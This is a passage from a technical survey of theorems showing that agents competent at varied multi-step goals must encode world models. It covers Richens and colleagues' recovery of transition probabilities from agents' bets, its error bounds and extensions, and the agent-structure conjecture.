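the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over the tasks $f$ according to how common or important they are. If this is zero, the animal loses nothing by confusing the two states. If it is positive, the best perception separates them, provided the animal has enough different percepts.

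Suppose the frog's pools are fresh, brackish or salty, all equally common. Laying eggs in a brackish pool has a payoff of 10, as does feeding in a fresh one, and every other payoff is 0. If the frog only lays eggs, it does equally well whether or not it can tell fresh pools from salty ones. If it also feeds, and can form three percepts, it should distinguish all three kinds of pool.

With only two percepts, the frog must perceive two of the three kinds of pool as the same. If feeding makes up 30% of its tasks, the average squared difference is 30 for fresh and salty, 70 for brackish and salty, and 100 for fresh and brackish. The frog does best to group fresh with salty, which means it perceives pools as good or bad for eggs, as the interface theory predicts. If feeding makes up 70%, the first two figures swap, so the frog does best to group brackish with salty, and its perception follows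 the actual order of saltiness.

What selection preserves therefore depends on how the tasks differ, not only on their number. Two tasks are enough to make the frog tell all three pools apart because they need different distinctions, while five made little difference in the simulations. Task variety matters for regulators too. Conant and Ashby judged theirs by a single measure of success, so their theorem could not rule out a jammed heater. Richens and colleagues require competence at a wide range of multi-step goals, so they get a much more detailed model.

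## How can a world model be recovered from an agent's choices?

If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out the transition probabilities of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues proved this in 2025 and calculated how far the observer's estimates can be from the truth. They see their result as completing a set of three problems: planning looks for a policy given an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal given an environment and a policy, and their procedure recovers the environment given a policy and goals.

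### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full. The transition probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action, and they never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out inescapable traps. An agent that can keep retrying will then eventually reach any state, even if each attempt might fail.

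The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a chosen action there. Each goal specifies whether the agent must do this now, at the next step, or eventually. Several of these goals can form a sequence of sub-goals, which the agent must complete in order. If it misses a sub-goal due at the next step, it fails the whole sequence. The number of sub-goals is the sequence's *depth*. A goal can also allow a choice of sequences, and its depth is then the depth of the longest one. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal allows two sequences, each of depth 3.

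The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that makes no random choices. For every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

Write $P$ for the true probability that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat{P}$ for the observer's estimate. The theorem states that the policy determines an estimate for every such transition with

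$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimates therefore have to get better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

### A bet on a stiff door

Suppose a robot faces a stiff door. Each time it pushes the door, it gets through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who does not know this probability gives the robot a goal that requires pushing the door exactly ten times, returning to the front of it after each success. If the robot begins by turning left, it achieves the goal by getting through at most $k$ times, whereas if it begins by turning right, it has to get through more than $k$ times.

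In the formal language, this is one goal with 1,024 permitted sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. The robot only needs the outcome to match any one of those that start with the turn it made.

After that first turn, the robot can do nothing to improve its chances. It can't stop early, because the goal requires ten pushes, and every push has the same chance of working. It can always get back to the door, and it has no deadline. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that an agent could even move at random between attempts and do just as well. The layout of the rest of the building has no effect on the odds, so the first turn is a bet on whether the door will open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times.

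The number of successes $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X = r) = \binom{10}{r}\, 0.3^{r}\, 0.7^{10-r}.$$

Adding these up gives the odds for each bet.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ | Optimal first turn | Turns allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Right | Right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right | Either |
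| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left | Left |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | Left | Left |

An optimal robot turns right when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2 and left when $k$ is 3 or more. The observer raises $k$ one step at a time until the robot first turns left, then divides that value of $k$ by the number of pushes. Here the estimate is 3/10, which happens to be exactly right. But an optimal robot would switch at 3 for any $P$ between about 0.26 and 0.355, so the observer can only place $P$ within that range. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

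The observer needs only the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so they can query the policy for that action and record it without letting the robot push the door. All the information about the door comes from the policy. By halving the range each time, the observer can find the switch for 100 pushes with about seven queries instead of trying every value.

If the robot is less reliable, the observer can still estimate where it switches, but less precisely. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot can make the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore err at $k = 2$, where the probabilities are 0.383 and 0.617, and at $k = 3$, where they are 0.350 and 0.650. At $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, the worse bet has less than a fifth of the better one's chance, so the robot must choose correctly. Its first left turn therefore comes at 2, 3 or 4, and the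 observer's estimate is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. With 100 pushes, the robot could err only when $k$ is between 28 and 31, so the estimate would be off by at most 0.02.

### From the switching point to the error bound

The proof turns this into a general limit. Let $m$ be the number of attempts and $k^*$ the value at which the agent first bets on "at most $k$". If a bet succeeds with probability $q$, the alternative succeeds with probability $1-q$, and the agent may choose the first bet only if $q \ge (1-\delta)(1-q)$. Rearranging this gives

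$$q \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

At $k^*$ the agent bet on at most $k^*$ successes. At $k^*-1$ it bet on more than $k^*-1$ successes, which means at least $k^*$. Each of these two outcomes must therefore have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. For a perfect agent this fraction is a half, so $k^*$ is the median number of successes. For $\delta = 0.5$ it is a third, so $k^*$ can be somewhat above or below the median.

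The remaining step is to show that $k^*$ can't be far from the average number of successes, $mP$. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity is at least $t$ standard deviations above its average is no more than $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same limit holds below the average. Since the chance of being at or beyond $k^*$ is at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$ on either side, $t^2$ can be at most $1/(1-\delta)$. Multiplying $t$ by the standard deviation and dividing by $m$ gives

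$$\left|\frac{k^*}{m} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{m(1-\delta)}}.$$

This formula uses the number of attempts, $m$, whereas the theorem uses the depth of the goal, $n$. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to get to the door and push it and another for where the robot ends up. The first turn adds one more sub-goal, so $m$ attempts require a depth of $n = 2m + 1$. Ten attempts, for example, need a depth of 21. Substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ into the formula gives the bound in the theorem.

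The bound is quite loose. For the robot with $\delta = 0.5$ and ten pushes, it allows an error of 0.205, while the largest possible error was 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with the same average and spread, and a binomial produces values far from its average less often than the inequality allows. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper estimate for reliable agents and deep goals, where the error scales as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$. A perfect agent has $\delta = 0$, so its error falls about tenfold when the depth rises tenfold.

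Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, compared the general 2025 bound with errors they measured in a small simulated world. At a depth of 100, the 2025 bound allowed an error of about 5.3 percentage points, while their bound allowed 0.67 points and stayed close to the measured errors. Their bound covers only transitions on which the agent has passed a test, and the tester must know the true probabilities to run it.

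### Common and rare events

Suppose $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$. For a transition with probability 0.5, the bound is about 0.075, so the estimate must be between 0.425 and 0.575. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is smaller in absolute terms but larger than the probability itself.

In this case the observer's estimate will be zero. An event with probability 0.01 fails to happen in 50 attempts about 60% of the time, so a good agent bets on "at most 0" from the start and on "at most $k$" at every later step. It would make the same bets if the event had probability 0.001 or were impossible. An agent that ignored the event would therefore do perfectly well on all these goals.

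This matters if the rare event is a bridge collapsing. If its probability is 0.01, the agent must handle more than 110 attempts, at a depth above 221, before the bound is smaller than the probability itself. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of its true value would take about 11,000 attempts, at a depth of around 22,000. Other goals might expose the agent's ignorance sooner, for instance a choice between causing the rare event and causing something even less likely. The proof doesn't use such goals, so its bound doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about rare events.

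The bound is zero for events that are impossible or certain. If the door never opens, for example, the bet on "more than 0" can't succeed and the bet on "at most 0" can't fail, so any agent with $\delta$ below 1 must choose correctly, and the procedure returns exactly zero. It also returns zero for sufficiently rare events, so an estimate of zero does not show that an event is impossible.

### Agents with only immediate goals

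Richens and colleagues prove that the multi-step goals are essential. They consider a *myopic* agent, whose only goals are to reach a chosen set of states in the next step. To be optimal, it only has to pick the action most likely to do so. Its policy therefore puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

For example, suppose the robot can push the door or kick it, and always pushes when its goal is to be on the other side at the next step. The observer learns that pushing works at least as often as kicking, but not whether either works 1% or 99% of the time. The general proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects, so any choices a myopic agent makes are optimal there. The shared chance of getting through the door could be any number from 0 to 1, and the observer can't rule out any of them from the agent's choices.

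Nayebi finds a similar gap for agents that bet on predictions. A single bet at even odds shows only which outcome is more likely, but bets at many different thresholds reveal the probability itself. In the door example, one push lets the observer compare only success with failure, so the robot's choice shows whether $P$ is above or below a half. Ten pushes create many events with different probabilities, which the observer can use as thresholds to locate $P$ more precisely.

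### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from records of random actions, between 500 and 10,000 steps long. For each length, the researchers trained ten agents on different records and averaged the results.

They used a simpler version of the bet. If failure is more likely than success, the agent chooses between failing $m$ times in a row and succeeding $k$ times in a row. With the stiff door, ten straight failures have a probability of 0.028, two straight successes 0.09 and three straight successes 0.027. An optimal robot therefore switches to failures at $k = 3$. The observer assumes the two options are equally likely at $k = 2.5$, solves $p^{2.5} = (1-p)^{10}$, and gets an estimate of about 0.28. This version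 needs only two sequences per goal instead of hundreds, but its guarantee is weaker.

Agents with 10,000 steps of experience gave an average error of 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For scale, when an action has five possible outcomes, their average probability is 0.2. Increasing the depth from 200 to 600 didn't reduce the error. Agents with only 500 steps of experience gave an average error of at least 0.155 at every depth. Presumably the remaining error comes from what the agents had learned, so deeper goals can't remove it.

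Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. Recovery still worked well on average. As agents gained experience, they could handle deeper goals with the same average regret, and the average error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, as the theorem would imply for agents that met its conditions.

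An agent can fail almost completely at some goals even when its world model is nearly accurate. If a door opens 51% of the time and the agent estimates 49%, then given a choice between betting that the door will open 300 times in a row and betting that it will stay shut 300 times in a row, the agent will choose the second. Its chance of success will be about six millionths of the best possible, so its failure rate is almost 1 even though its estimate is off by only two percentage points. The bets in the main proof penalize small errors less, because one of the two options always has a probability of at least a half, and an agent whose estimate is nearly right chooses wrongly only when the options are almost equally likely.

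A bigger limitation is that every agent in the experiment built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire the same information. It still shows that the procedure can reconstruct a model from behaviour, because the procedure used only the agent's policy.

### Whose model is it?

The 2025 theorem recovers the environment's real transition probabilities, whereas the probabilities in the coherence theorems only have to fit the agent's choices. Its estimates are accurate because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

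Richens and colleagues also consider assuming only that the agent's choices are good according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. Levine gives the example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery destination. The original theorem does not apply, because the drone would fail at too many goals. If the drone planned well with its faulty map, the modified version could recover the mislabeling.

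That version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. The original theorem does not assume this, and it shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The procedure can also miss knowledge the agent has. An agent might have an excellent model but plan badly with it, and its poor choices would then give poor estimates of the model. Researchers who examine the agent's internal workings might still find the model. The observer must also be able to list the environment's states and set goals in terms of them, which is simple in a world with 20 states but not in a city.

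### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Many AI systems learn by *model-free* methods, which adjust the policy directly to improve its score without requiring it to predict the results of its actions. On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues list three robot-control systems, PaLM-E, π0 and RT-2, as highly competent examples. They conclude from their theorem that there is "no model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that researchers should focus on learning good world models.

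Model-free methods are attractive partly because the real world is so hard to model. But if an agent meets the theorem's conditions, its policy contains enough information to simulate the environment. Producing that policy therefore requires learning at least as much about the world as a good model would contain, so leaving out the model doesn't avoid the difficulty. Richens and colleagues infer that where nobody can learn an accurate model, no agent can be reliable at long sequences of goals.

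But this conclusion is about what the finished agent contains, not which training method to use. A model-free method might well produce an agent that meets the conditions, and the agent's policy would then encode a world model that nobody set out to build. Richens and colleagues rely on this possibility when they propose extracting world models from capable model-free agents. One could even argue that there is less reason to build a separate model if varied training supplies the information anyway.

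The theorem also requires a "general" agent to be competent at every goal up to depth $n$. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$, so no training could cover them all. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent that falls short of optimal, and whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state, can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals get deeper without limit. Their result is narrow, since an agent with no memory is badly equipped for goals that it must complete in order. It also doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the depth in advance.

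The proof requires far less than competence at every goal. For each transition, it uses only one bet per value of $k$, so 50 attempts require about 50 bets. That makes the condition easier to meet, but the bets are unlike the tasks people want robots to do, such as delivering parcels. In one bet, for example, a robot must choose between getting through a door at most 14 times and getting through it more often. The theorem would not apply to a robot that delivered every parcel but had never learned to make such choices. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough to imply a world model, but they leave identifying them to future work.

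They also apply the argument to evolution. An animal that had to get either-or choices of this kind right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, would need a world model. They suggest this might explain how abilities such as planning arose without special pressures like a complicated social life. This depends on animals having faced enough choices in which the exact odds mattered, and the theorem doesn't show that they did.

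Richens and colleagues go too far when they write, in the lay summary of the July 2025 version of *General agents need world models*, that there is "no capability without understanding". Their myopic agent is optimal at every goal it has, yet its choices are compatible with any probability for any single transition. Lu and colleagues add that an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about parts of the world that its tasks don't depend on. The theorem does rule out an agent that wins these bets across the whole environment while its policy carries no information about the odds.

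## How far do the world-model theorems reach?

The 2025 theorem applies to an agent that sees the whole state, makes no random choices and can handle every goal up to some depth in one unchanging environment. Researchers have since relaxed each of these conditions, and in most cases an agent that does well enough must still carry information about its world. The tasks determine how much information it must carry and about which parts of the world.

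### New environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, published a year before that theorem, Richens and Everitt kept the goal fixed and changed the environment instead. Their environment is a network of variables, some of which influence others, as a disease influences its symptoms. The agent makes a single decision, and its score depends on that decision and some of the variables. A *shift* is an outside change to a variable, such as fixing it at one value. The agent knows which shift has happened but can't practise under it.

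Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally under every shift and every random mixture of shifts, its decisions determine a causal model of all the variables that affect its score. The model includes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

Suppose a greenhouse has a vent and a fan. The vent is open half the time. The fan runs 80% of the time when the vent is open and 20% of the time when it is shut. Opening the vent may trigger the fan, or the running fan may blow the vent open. Both explanations fit these figures exactly, so nobody can tell which is right just by watching.

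The agent gets a point for correctly saying whether the fan is running. An observer tells it about a mixed shift, in which someone has wedged the vent shut with probability $q$ and has otherwise switched the fan on by hand. If the vent controls the fan, the fan is running with probability $0.2q + (1-q)$, which falls below a half once $q$ passes 0.625. An optimal agent changes its answer from "running" to "off" at that point. If the fan controls the vent, wedging the vent has no effect on the fan. The fan then runs with probability $0.5q + (1-q)$, which never falls below a half, so the agent has no reason to change its answer. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.625 can therefore infer that the vent influences the fan, and can calculate the 20% chance that the fan runs when the vent is shut.

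The agent does not have to be perfect. When its regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, though the observer may miss weak influences. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to choose well under any of these shifts. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so they must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

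The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, an agent maximising its average score can ignore a variable that affects how widely the score varies but not its average. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the score through the environment, which excludes most tasks with several steps. Yamin and colleagues credit Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan with extending the theorem to such tasks in 2025. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with outside changes to every variable, including ones it can't see.

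The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If an agent has only watched the greenhouse, its data fit both explanations, so without further assumptions no learning method can guarantee that the agent will cope when someone wedges the vent.

### Why new goals require less knowledge

Richens and colleagues use a similar pair of variables to show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a robot's goals are different combinations of vent and fan states in the greenhouse. To plan, it needs only the probability of each combination after each of its actions. Both explanations can give the same probabilities, and then the best plan for each goal is the same under either explanation.

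Once someone wedges the vent shut, the fan is off 80% of the time if the vent controls it and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A robot choosing between a job that needs the fan off and another job that succeeds 65% of the time has to know whether the vent controls the fan.

Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since they give the results of the agent's own actions. But Nayebi points out that they don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing a door and kicking it each work half the time, and a robot has just pushed it and failed. A kick would also have failed if pushes and kicks work at the same moments, but would have succeeded if they work at opposite moments. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which is true even from a perfect record on the 2025 goals.

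### Random choices and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random. If the robot betting on how often it will get through a stiff door tosses a coin to choose its bet, it wins half the time whatever the door is like. This is always at least half the best possible rate, so the robot meets the condition with $\delta = 0.5$ while knowing nothing about the door. A robot that makes no random choices can't do this. With the same $\delta$ and ten pushes, its bets still put the estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

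Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5. The observer now looks for the value of $k$ at which the robot becomes more likely to bet on "at most $k$" than on "more than $k$". With $m$ attempts, the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For 100 attempts at a door that opens 30% of the time, with $\delta = 0.1$, this bound allows an error of 0.074. The 2025 bound for a robot that makes no random choices allows 0.048. As $\delta$ approaches 0.5, $L$ grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

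Both theorems limit the agent's failure rate on every goal, whereas Nayebi limits only its average regret. If the better of two bets wins 75% of the time, choosing the worse one gives up two-thirds of the achievable success, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 on such bets can choose wrongly at most 7.5% of the time. If the better bet wins only 51% of the time, choosing the worse one gives up about 4%, so the agent could choose wrongly every time and stay within the limit. The argument therefore relies on bets that are not close to even.

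The conclusion is then also about the average. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, counting every possible next state. An average error of 0.01 across them could mean that 20 are completely wrong and the rest are exact. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but it is less acceptable if one of the 20 is the probability that a bridge collapses.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. The new proof needs only the simpler bets between a run of successes and a run of failures that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error falls roughly in proportion to $\log m / m$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the general bound.

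A small misjudgement can make an agent fail almost completely at these bets, so an agent needs a very accurate estimate just to keep its failure rate below a fixed limit. This is why the result only appears to get a better model from a less capable agent.

### Hidden state

The same paper drops the condition that the agent sees the whole state. The robot betting on the door does just as well if it wanders at random after its first turn, so a blindfolded robot has the same odds as a sighted one and needs the same knowledge to make the right first turn.

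Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks identical to the robot. The result depends on the goals being about the real state of the door, because the robot might achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it had. If the goals were about what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering is slow.

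Nayebi uses goals that are bets on what the agent will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. Even-odds bets of this kind are not enough to recover the probabilities. For example, suppose a sealed box contains a ruby with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, and opening the box permanently reveals whether the ruby is there. Any bet about what the agent will see depends only on whether there is a ruby. At even odds, the best choice is the same in both environments, so even a perfect record of the agent's bets can't reveal which probability is correct.

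Nayebi's solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten tickets, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the probability of a ruby is 0.72, an optimal agent prefers the ruby to seven of the tickets, and the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. For $K$ evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the average squared error is at most

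$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15, and adding more tickets can't bring the bound below about 0.14.

The stiff door needed no lottery tickets because the robot could push it repeatedly, but there is no second attempt once a box is opened. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav allow repeated attempts by assuming that the environment can restart. (POMDPs are environments with hidden state.) Under this assumption, they prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

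The resets need not recreate the earlier situation exactly. If the observer accepts situations in which the agent should have nearly the same beliefs, the error increases by a small, limited amount and the procedure needs exponentially fewer samples. This makes the assumption reasonable for a simulated robot, which can restart as often as needed, but less reasonable for the doctor, who can't return a patient to the moment before treatment.

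### Agents that must work out where they are

The robot at two identical-looking junctions had an average regret of at least a third if its memory was the same at both. Nayebi generalises this to any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. If the best bets win at least 75% of the time and pairs of this kind make up 30% of all tests, an agent that confuses all of them has an overall regret of at least 0.1, so an agent with lower regret must tell some of them apart.

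Yamin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an agent that isn't told which environment it is in. How much its memory must differ between two environments, at a shared state where they need different actions, depends on how often it reaches that state, how much a wrong action costs and how close to optimal it is. For example, if it always reaches the state and loses at most a tenth of the cost of a wrong action, an observer could tell the environments apart from its memory at least 90% of the time. (This ignores discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less.)

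They tested the idea in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it has to reach, but in one of the two environments someone has swapped the "up" and "down" controls. Yamin and colleagues trained each type of neural network eight times:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, remembers states | 75% |
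| Recurrent network, remembers states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

The network without memory could have reached 50% by guessing, but it often failed to choose a branch before time ran out. Its score therefore reflects a failure of training as well as a lack of information. Training was also imperfect for the recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step. One that had information about the controls reached only 78%.

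The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agent first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agent entered an arm and came back, it was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory, and 50% of the time for the one without.

The experiment does not quite match the theorem, which measures performance against an agent that knows the controls from the start and so passes the fork only once. An agent without this knowledge has nothing useful to remember on its first visit, so it can't be close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply. The experiment does support the looser claim that agents that recover from a wrong turn remember what they learned from it.

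A memory that distinguishes two environments need not describe either one, since a single bit meaning "controls swapped" might be enough. To recover transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues add goals whose values depend only on the next state, and assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate those values. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the values are predictions about the next state.

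Nayebi compares memory that tracks a change of circumstances to a basic form of emotion. The theorem gives little support for this comparison, since the single bit that records whether the controls are swapped would count as such memory.

### How much of the world does the model have to cover?

A robot stacking blocks doesn't need to predict what would happen if it tried to lift a block from underneath another one. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study agents that plan using only *afforded* actions, which reliably do what the agent intends in the current state. They prove that if an agent is good at deep tasks using these actions, its policy encodes a partial model that covers only those actions. Lu and colleagues narrow the claim further, to single transitions on which the agent has passed a test.

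Khetarpal and colleagues also allow the agent to miss its performance target on a small share of tasks. If the agent comes within 0.1 of the best possible success rate on 95% of tasks of depth 100, their bound gives less than a 3% chance that an estimate is off by more than about 0.105. But the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. That seems unlikely for bets about the same action, because a robot that misjudges a door tends to get several bets about that door wrong.

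Their experiments test a different claim, that restricting a model to afforded actions makes planning easier. A language model predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward within its limit of four simulations. A search over only the actions that the language model classified as possible needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished the task in five steps. These are averages over only four runs, and the experiments don't show whether a competent agent contains a partial model.

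Harwood and colleagues measure how little information about its environment an agent needs to maximise a single reward. Their result, exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits for $n$ states and $m$ actions, requires every policy to be best in an equal share of environments. They prove this by symmetry. If the best policy in one environment turns left in some state, swapping the effects of "left" and "right" in that state gives another environment, where the best policy turns right there and is otherwise unchanged. Swaps like this pair up the environments, so no policy is best in more of them than any other. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the states and is not the same in all of them.

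For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities. Specifying just one of these to the nearest tenth takes more than three bits. The 2025 procedure gets much more information from an agent with many goals. Using bets on 100 attempts, it would collect about seven yes-or-no answers per probability, or about 13,300 in total.

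The figure of 46 bits also assumes an observer who starts with no idea what any action does. If the observer already knows that "forward" usually moves the robot forward, many policies are unlikely to be best, and learning the best one gives less information on average.

An observer can learn more from each goal by seeing how highly an agent values each action, not only which action it chooses. Many agents store these values as estimates of future reward. The Bellman equation gives an action's value as the average worth of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the values to the probabilities in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*.

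Suppose an action can lead to one of three rooms, worth 10, 4 and 0 points for some goal, and the agent values the action at 6.2. The probabilities could be 50%, 30% and 20%, but 62%, 0% and 38% would also fit. For a second goal, the rooms are worth 0, 10 and 5 points, and the agent values the action at 4. Only the first set of probabilities fits both goals. If each action had a single certain result, one goal would be enough to identify the result, provided no two rooms were worth the same. For uncertain results, Letcher and colleagues prove that as many goals as states are enough, as long as the goals differ suitably.

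In practice they needed fewer goals. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. It took four goals when wind could blow the agent off course and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions. The recovered model was accurate even for variables that did not appear in the rewards. A policy trained only inside this model was nearly optimal at reaching particular rotation speeds, which were goals the original agent had never been given. Presumably this works because the arm's speed affects where it will be next, so an agent can't value positions accurately without taking speed into account.

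In another task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents trained on position and agents trained on speed had almost identical models. Better agents also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The method needs access to the agent's values and rewards, and errors in the values limit the model's accuracy.

### What the tasks must include

Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative". No theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its tasks depend on. Each kind of knowledge therefore needs its own kind of task:

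| Knowledge | Tasks that make it necessary |
|---|---|
| Best action in each state | Maximising one reward |
| How likely an action is to have each result | Choices that depend on how often it happens over many attempts |
| The same for some actions only | Such choices about those actions |
| The probability of a hidden fact | Choices between it and lotteries with many different odds, or repeated attempts after resets |
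| Which environment the agent is in | A shared state that needs different actions, with evidence available beforehand |
| Which variables influence which | Good decisions under outside changes to every variable |
| What would have happened otherwise | None of the above, unless every action has a certain result |

The dependence on tasks also means that agents with the same tasks should resemble each other in some ways. Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories group histories in the same way. One robot might store "safe" and "unsafe" where another stores 1 and 0, but a simple translation connects them. The condition on memory is strong, because a network with spare capacity can store details it doesn't need for its tasks, and two such networks may store different ones.

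## Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Agent-like behaviour does not always imply agent-like structure, and whether it usually does is an open question. A computer running a stored script can steer the world for a while without planning anything, and the world-model theorems hold even for an agent that is only a very long lookup table. Researchers hope to prove the weaker claim that a system with a short program that keeps performing well in varied surroundings very probably contains a world model and a search process. The proofs so far cover only very simple machines, and a wall-following robot has all the structure they require.

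### How the question took shape

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question in alignment research to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and admitted that neither term had a clear meaning. He did not accept a giant look-up table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to fill in such a table might be to run an agent-like program. His fuller version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the table's history instead of in the table itself.

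That protects the conjecture but weakens it. A digger wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, and on this version the "search" behind the routine could be the evolution of its ancestors. If any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search, and anything that carries information about the world counts as a world model, the conjecture is almost bound to be true. It then doesn't help anyone find out what is inside a particular wasp or neural network.

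In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) sets out what he would accept as a theorem showing that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure in the system itself. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and its proof. The theorem would assume that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. It would conclude that the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or the optimisation behind it gets stronger.

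Wentworth defines a search process as a part that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. The world model is a part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each part interacts with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs. Random noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the world model, doesn't violate this condition.

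Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which excludes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem. He also excludes proofs that assume an environment with no hidden state. The 2025 theorem about goal-conditioned policies would be excluded for both reasons.

Wentworth sets a higher bar for a disproof, which has to cover every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide interesting facts about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, but he argues that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. If someone showed him a physical counterexample, he might well conclude that his problem statement had left something out. This is reasonable for an idea at such an early stage, but it means that the conjecture's survival so far is not much evidence for it.

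### Altair's formalisation

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six who tried to make the problem precise. In Altair's setting, a policy and an environment take turns, each updating an internal state in response to the other. The formalisation then needs five things:

- a class of environments, varied enough that no simple trick works in all of them;
- a class of policies, which includes tables, planners and whatever trained networks turn out to be;
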